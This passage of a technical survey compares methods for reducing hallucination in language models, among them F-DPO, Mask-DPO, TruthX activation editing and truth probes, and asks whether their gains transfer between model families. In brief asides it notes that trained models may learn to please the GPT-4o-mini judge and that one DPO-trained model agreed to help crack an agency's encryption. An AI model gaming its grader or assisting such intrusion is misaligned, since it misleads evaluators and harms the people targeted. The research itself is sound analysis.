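Tian's models and Kang's each trained and tested on a single kind of task. Yuan and colleagues asked what happens elsewhere. They trained Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama-3 8B Instruct on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore, and then tested four things:

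- biographies of 44 other people;
- 100 open-ended prompts on many subjects;
- 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he received the 1921 prize, and Niels Bohr the 1922 one);
- 946 questions with short answers, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

The first two columns below are FActScores and the others are accuracy. "Atomic pairs" are the team's proposed remedy.

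| | Biographies | Open-ended prompts | False premises | Short answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| with DPO | 87.4% | 62.4% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| with DPO and atomic pairs | 88.1% | 63.7% | 39.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| with DPO | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| with DPO and atomic pairs | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% |

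DPO on biographies made biographies more accurate and helped slightly with open-ended prompts, but it lowered short-answer accuracy in both models. The drop was only 3 or 4 points, but Yuan and colleagues also found a drop in both models with each of the four other preference-training algorithms they tried.

On the false-premise test, the same training raised Llama-2's score by 13 points and lowered Llama-3's by 27. Four of the five algorithms lowered Llama-3's score, and the largest drop was nearly 36 points. (The paper gives 8.47% as the largest drop, but that matches an average over all four tests.) Biography prompts always have an answer, so training on them never rewards a model for rejecting the question. This might explain why Llama-3's score fell, but not why Llama-2's rose. Llama-3 was good at spotting false premises before this training, while Llama-2's score had much less room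 to fall.

Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that training changed the models too little outside biographies. They ran the trained Llama-2's outputs through the original model and counted the tokens that the original would have ranked lower. Such tokens were less than a third as common on open-ended prompts as on biographies, which may explain why answers to open-ended prompts improved so little. Under-alignment can't explain the worst results, because a model that has hardly changed would not lose 27 points on a test. The analysis did not cover false-premise questions or short answers, where the losses occurred.

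The remedy is to add preference pairs about single facts. The team splits the biographies into separate claims and repeatedly asks the model whether each claim is true. They drop claims that the model always or never judges correctly, and for each remaining claim they pair a right verdict with a wrong one. Adding 2,063 such pairs raised the average over the four tests for every algorithm, by 0.1 to 2.6 points for Llama-2 and 3.6 to 9.5 points for Llama-3. With DPO, however, Llama-3 still averaged only 76.2%, below the 78.2% it scored before any preference training.

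It is also unclear why the atomic pairs help. Control pairs that the team made from trivia questions about famous people did better than atomic pairs on short answers but usually worse on false premises. However, the trivia pairs contain answers, whereas the atomic pairs contain verdicts on statements, so the help with false premises could come from practice at calling statements false, regardless of which facts the statements contain. Mask-DPO, a later method, also works on units smaller than a whole response, namely sentences.

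As Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs, Llama 2-Chat's scores on biographies and open-ended prompts soon stopped rising, while its short-answer accuracy fell sharply. Using a wider range of prompts looks more promising than adding biographies. FLAME drew its pairs from many kinds of instruction, and its 70B model beat the ordinary assistant by 7.1 points on fact-based general instructions and by 6.0 points on the collection from which Yuan and colleagues took their open-ended prompts. FLAME did not test false premises, where Yuan and colleagues found the largest loss, so that loss remains unexamined at 70B.

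## Whether results carry over between model families

Most of the training results so far come from Llama models. Whether they hold for Qwen, Gemma or GPT-2 depends on what has to carry over:

- A recipe carries over if rerunning the whole procedure on a different model gives a similar improvement.
- Training data carry over if examples made with one model improve another.
- A learned part carries over if a direction or a set of weights found in one model works in another without further training.

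Kaplan's group repeated a training procedure on Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3.1 and found the same damage from unfamiliar facts that Gekhman had found in Google's PaLM 2. This result doesn't show whether weights from one of those models would work in another. Hallucination here means a false statement about the world, except where a study supplies a source text.

### F-DPO on seven models

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, applied the same method, a modified version of DPO called F-DPO, to seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The method starts with preference pairs from Skywork, a public collection, and uses GPT-4o-mini to label every response as factual or hallucinated.

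The first change in F-DPO is label flipping, which swaps the two responses if the preferred one is hallucinated and the other is factual. For example, an annotator might prefer a polished answer that says the chemist Marta Zielińska was born in Warsaw to a plain one that correctly says Radom. Flipping makes the plain answer the preferred one. A language model also wrote false versions of correct answers for the dataset. In 20,000 of the final 45,000 pairs, the preferred response is factual and the other is hallucinated. In the rest, both are factual or both are hallucinated.

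The second change is a margin term, which affects only those 20,000 mixed pairs. Their loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin from ordinary DPO and $\lambda$ is a penalty, set to 100 in the main experiments. Differentiating shows that each mixed pair has a weight of $\sigma(\beta(\lambda-m))$ in training. The paper gives no value for $\beta$. With the common choice of 0.1, the weights are:

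| Margin $m$ | Ordinary DPO | $\lambda = 20$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

With a penalty of 100, a mixed pair's training weight stays close to 1 long after the model has learned to separate the two responses, while the weight of a pair with equal labels falls as it does under ordinary DPO. A weight can't exceed 1, so penalties above 100 should add little, as is also stated in the paper.

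The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy. The first three columns of figures are for held-out Skywork prompts, and the last two are for AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions.

| | Skywork, before | Skywork, ordinary DPO | Skywork, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
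| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO raised the Skywork hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in six but raised it in Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%, although the paper claims consistent improvement over the starting models. All the Skywork rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. If so, the rise in Gemma-2-2B under F-DPO is only nine responses and the fall in Gemma-2-9B is two, and either could easily be due to chance. So could three of the five increases under ordinary DPO.

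F-DPO clearly helped all five Qwen and Llama models but made no clear difference to the two Gemma models. Low starting hallucination rates don't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-14B started at the same 7.2% as Gemma-2-9B and fell to 0.8%. The F-DPO paper lists a single learning rate for all seven models, so the method might work on Gemma with other settings.

The effects of the separate components also differed between models. On Qwen2.5-14B, flipping alone gave a hallucination rate of 3.6%, the margin alone 3.2%, and both together 0.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, flipping alone gave 6.4% and the margin alone 8.8%, barely below ordinary DPO, so the margin seems to have contributed almost nothing. Leaving out the 10,000 pairs in which both responses were hallucinated made Qwen2.5-14B worse (2.4%) but Qwen2-7B better (6.2%), so the best version of a recipe may differ even within a family.

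GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and judged the results, without reference texts. Its scores correlated fairly well with human scores on a sample (0.8), but the trained models could still have learned to produce answers that this judge rates highly. The scores also mix factual accuracy with safety. When a model trained with ordinary DPO agreed to help crack an agency's encryption, the judge scored the reply 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal actions. The F-DPO model's refusal scored 9. Some of the fall in "hallucination" may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests.

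On AlpacaEval, three of the seven models had a higher hallucination rate after F-DPO than before. For two of them, the increase was a tenth of a point. The third was Qwen3-8B, which had improved the most on Skywork. Before training, its rate was more than twice that of the older Qwen2-7B on Skywork but about the same on AlpacaEval. F-DPO may have corrected something odd about how Qwen3-8B answered the Skywork prompts, as well as any false claims.

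Chaduvula and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA. Their method raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the best true answer highest from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. This result doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but it isn't evidence about the other families.

### Mask-DPO and data from another model

All seven F-DPO models learned from the same pairs, so a model can improve without writing its own training data. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B Instruct to test directly whether a model's own data works better.

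Ordinary DPO also raises the probability of any false claim in the preferred response. To avoid this, Mask-DPO has a separate model, ANAH-v2, check each sentence, and replaces the DPO margin with

$$m_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{\substack{i \in y_w \\ \text{true}}} \log\frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{j \in y_l \\ \text{false}}} \log\frac{\pi(s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j)}$$

Here $s_i$ is a sentence, and its probability is conditioned on the prompt and the earlier sentences. Training therefore excludes false sentences in the preferred response $y_w$ and true sentences in the other response $y_l$.

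For the main experiment, the team sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1 itself and paired the most accurate with the least accurate. In one variation, InternLM2-7B, a model from a different developer, wrote both answers. In another, Llama-3.1 wrote both but saw a reference document when writing the preferred one. The test had 177 questions on topics that did not occur in training.

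| Source of the training answers | True sentences | False sentences | Share true (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1's own answers | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| InternLM2's answers | 419 | 297 | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.1's own, with a document for the preferred answer | 877 | 1,347 | 39.4% | 16.2% |

InternLM2's answers produced only about a third of the improvement that Llama's own answers did. The ratio is nearly the same on FActScore, which matters because ANAH-v2 was used both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results. That overlap may be why the gain is 28 points on ANAH-v2's measure and only 6 on FActScore.

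The gap may exist because InternLM2 encodes different facts, so Llama learned to favour some claims it had no basis for. It may also exist because preference training works best on mistakes the model itself makes, and Llama may seldom make InternLM2's mistakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one donor and one recipient. A donor with training similar to Llama's might do better. Tian et al. improved Llama-2 with answers from the first Llama, though that result doesn't show how much more Llama-2's own answers would have helped.

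In the document-assisted version, training on better answers made the model worse, as FLAME also found with retrieved text. This apparently happened because Llama learned that preferred answers are long and detailed. The model's answers grew from about 5 sentences to nearly 13, and most of the added sentences were false. The text in this version came from the model being trained, so using a model's own text doesn't prevent the problem if the two answers come from different prompts.

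Gu and colleagues suggest that models differ in which topics they represent as close together, and that training on a topic mostly helps with nearby topics. To test this, they split the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them, and trained on each half. When they measured distances using Llama-3.1's own representations, Llama-3.1 scored 4.5 points higher after training on the near half than on the far half. When they used InternLM2's representations instead, the difference was 0.2 points. For InternLM2, the difference was 2.4 points using its own representations and 0.7 using Llama-3.1's.

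The result for InternLM2 is weak evidence because it is hard to distinguish from noise. Llama scored about 71% with each of two random halves of the topics and about 69% with each half chosen using InternLM2's map, so scores can vary by about 2 points for other reasons.

Questions are easier to reuse across models than answers. With the same amount of data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics. A team applying this method to a new model would benefit from keeping a broad list of questions and having the new model write its own answers.

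### TruthX and related models

A learned direction is harder to transfer between models than a dataset, because models don't share a coordinate system for their activations. Suppose two models each store an activation as two numbers, and the first number represents truth in model A but the second does in model B. Adding to the first number would make model A more truthful but have an unrelated effect on model B. Real models have thousands of coordinates, and their random starting weights largely determine what each one comes to represent. The number of coordinates often differs too, with 1,600 in a GPT-2 XL hidden state and 4,096 in a Llama-2 7B one.

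Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, trained an editor for activations and tested how far it carries over. They ran true and false answers to the same question through a model and recorded the activations at words that occur in both. A small network then compressed each activation into two vectors, one for meaning and one for truthfulness. Its training pulled the truthfulness vectors of true answers together and pushed them away from those of false ones. The editing direction is the difference between the two averages:

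$$\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

While the model generates text, the editor makes two copies of the truthfulness vector, adding $\delta$ to one and subtracting it from the other. It converts both back to full-sized activations and takes their difference, $\Delta$. It then replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, it does this at 10 of the 64 attention and feed-forward modules. One test question was what happens if you find a penny and pick it up. The unedited model's answer was that you will have good luck for the rest of the day. The edited model's answer was that you gain nothing beyond the penny, and editing in the opposite direction produced a "magical land of pennies and rainbows".

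With the editor, Llama 2-Chat 7B's share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.9% to 65.5%. The size of this gain depends heavily on the baseline, because *Truth Forest* had reported 58.6% for the same unedited model. The editor was trained on TruthfulQA questions, kept separate from those in each test, and it improved results much less on other benchmarks. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 54.9% to 59.6% on Natural Questions and stayed at 66.8% on TriviaQA.

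TruthX raised TruthfulQA scores by an average of 20% across 13 models, including Llama, Mistral, Baichuan and ChatGLM, but each model needed its own editor. On the project's code page, ictnlp provides separate TruthX weights for each of the 13 and tells users to pair them with the matching language model. Zhang and colleagues report that an editor can be reused directly only between homologous models, meaning models trained one from another, such as a base model and its chat version. TruthX is therefore good evidence that a method can work across model families even when its trained weights don't transfer between them.

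Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found the same boundary between model families in attention heads. They gave models a text, a question and an answer, and trained a probe on each head to tell whether the text supported the answer. Each head's score is its probe's accuracy. Vicuna-7B's scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with those of models built from it to handle images, even when the probes for the two models used different datasets. Its scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.08 with those of Mistral-7B, an unrelated model.

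Differences in attention weights may explain these correlations. By the study's measure, the weights differ by about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, and by about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Mistral may still have heads that track the text despite the low correlation. The comparison matches heads by their position in the network, and there is no reason to expect similar heads to be in the same position in unrelated models.

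Choi and colleagues tested whether the scores are useful to a related model by strengthening the heads in Vicuna that scored high in its base model, Llama-2 7B. Vicuna's accuracy at judging whether answers were hallucinated rose from 38.9% to 48.5%, but random guessing would get about 50%. The share of positive cases it caught rose from 9% to 69%, so the change may mostly have made it give one verdict more often. Image descriptions provide better evidence. Using Vicuna's scores in LLaVA-1.5, a descendant of Vicuna that processes images, cut the share of sentences mentioning an object that wasn't in the image from 23.0% to 17.4%.

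### Probes in other models

A truth probe only reads activations, so it is easier to transfer between models than an editor. A probe trained on a base model works about as well on a tuned version of that model as one trained on the tuned version itself. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes on the base version of Mistral-7B and used them on the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, the transferred probe was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the tuned model. The transferred probe was slightly better on Spanish–English translations, and results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

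Using a probe across model families requires a common set of coordinates. *Rift* (2026) builds one from 48 shared anchors. It describes each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations for the anchors, which gives 48 numbers that mean roughly the same in every model. A probe trained on these numbers in one family can then detect lies in another. Across six pairings of models, such a probe ranked a random lie above a random honest answer between 87% and 98% of the time.

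However, the models could have answered correctly and told those lies because the prompt asked for them, which is quite different from guessing the birthplace of an unfamiliar chemist. The lies may also have differed in length from the honest answers, and a check for this across families gave mixed results. *Rift* is evidence that a detector can transfer between families, but not that a detector of fabrication can. Its method also doesn't provide a way to change the other model's output.

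Even within one model, a probe may fail on statements unlike those it was trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. Probes from layers 4 to 10 got the negated statements almost exactly backwards, while those from middle layers worked. Moving a probe to another model therefore also requires finding a suitable layer there.

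Some probes generalize between topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked published probes for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. The probes had been trained on statements comparing the size of two numbers. Both were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, whereas a classifier given only the wording of the statements was 49% accurate. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that training probes on a wider variety of datasets improves generalization more than adding examples does. "Universal" in that title means across datasets within one model, not across models.

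*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for GPT-2. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.50 to 0.51 on three other datasets for the GPT-2 models, where 0.50 is chance. The best model, Qwen2-7B, scored 0.66. Training on several datasets at once raised the GPT-2 scores by at most 5.2 points. According to the paper, its GPT-2 models differ from the others in both type and size, so it is unclear which is responsible. Since the TruthfulQA probes fail on other datasets even within GPT-2, there is little reason to transfer them to another model family.

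### What carries over to GPT-2

A TruthX editor or a set of head scores from Llama-2 cannot be expected to work in GPT-2, because the two models share no weights. Repeating the same methods on GPT-2 is more likely to work. In the storage experiments, the GPT-2 and Llama architectures held about the same number of facts per parameter after enough exposures, so GPT-2's architecture is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

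Training on FaithDial's edited dialogues reduced how much GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B each generated that was unsupported by the supplied text. The studies of the two models used different tests and judges, so the effect sizes aren't comparable.

Factual accuracy depends on what a model knows, and F-DPO had mixed results on it in the models closest in size to GPT-2. It lowered the hallucination rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 43.2% to 30.0%. Three repeated runs averaged 29.2% with F-DPO and 41.3% with ordinary DPO, so the improvement was not limited to one run. Llama-3.2-1B is smaller than the largest GPT-2, so a model doesn't need 7 billion parameters to benefit. Gemma-2-2B, which is larger than both, did not benefit.

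Both of those models differ from GPT-2 in ways that could matter more than size:

- They learned from far more text, so they have more correct knowledge for training to bring out.
- They could already follow instructions. GPT-2 is a base model and would need supervised fine-tuning before anyone could run F-DPO on it.
- F-DPO trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, twice as long as GPT-2 can read.

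Methods that rank a model's own answers are also harder to apply to GPT-2, because it often produces no correct answer to prefer. The largest GPT-2 answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly. If every sampled answer had that chance of being right, ten samples would include a correct one for only about a third of the questions. The real share would be lower, because the correct answers would cluster on the few questions that GPT-2 knows. Mask-DPO discards pairs without a correct answer. Llama could supply correct answers, but many of them would contain facts unfamiliar to GPT-2.

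Abstention training looks more promising for GPT-2 because it needs only a list of questions the model gets wrong. The model must, however, be able to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Zucchet's 44-million-parameter model was less confident about people it had never seen, so even a small network can make this distinction to some extent. Each method is still worth testing on GPT-2 before it is relied on, because when Miao and Kearns repeated some training examples late in fine-tuning, fabrication fell in T5 but rose in GPT-2.

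A direct test could give the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the base version of Llama-3.2-1B the same supervised fine-tuning. Each model would then write answers to a shared list of questions for use in its own preference training. A judge that had no part in labelling the data would count the true claims, false claims and refusals before and after preference training. Training a second version of each model on the other's answers would show how much of the benefit depends on using a model's own text.
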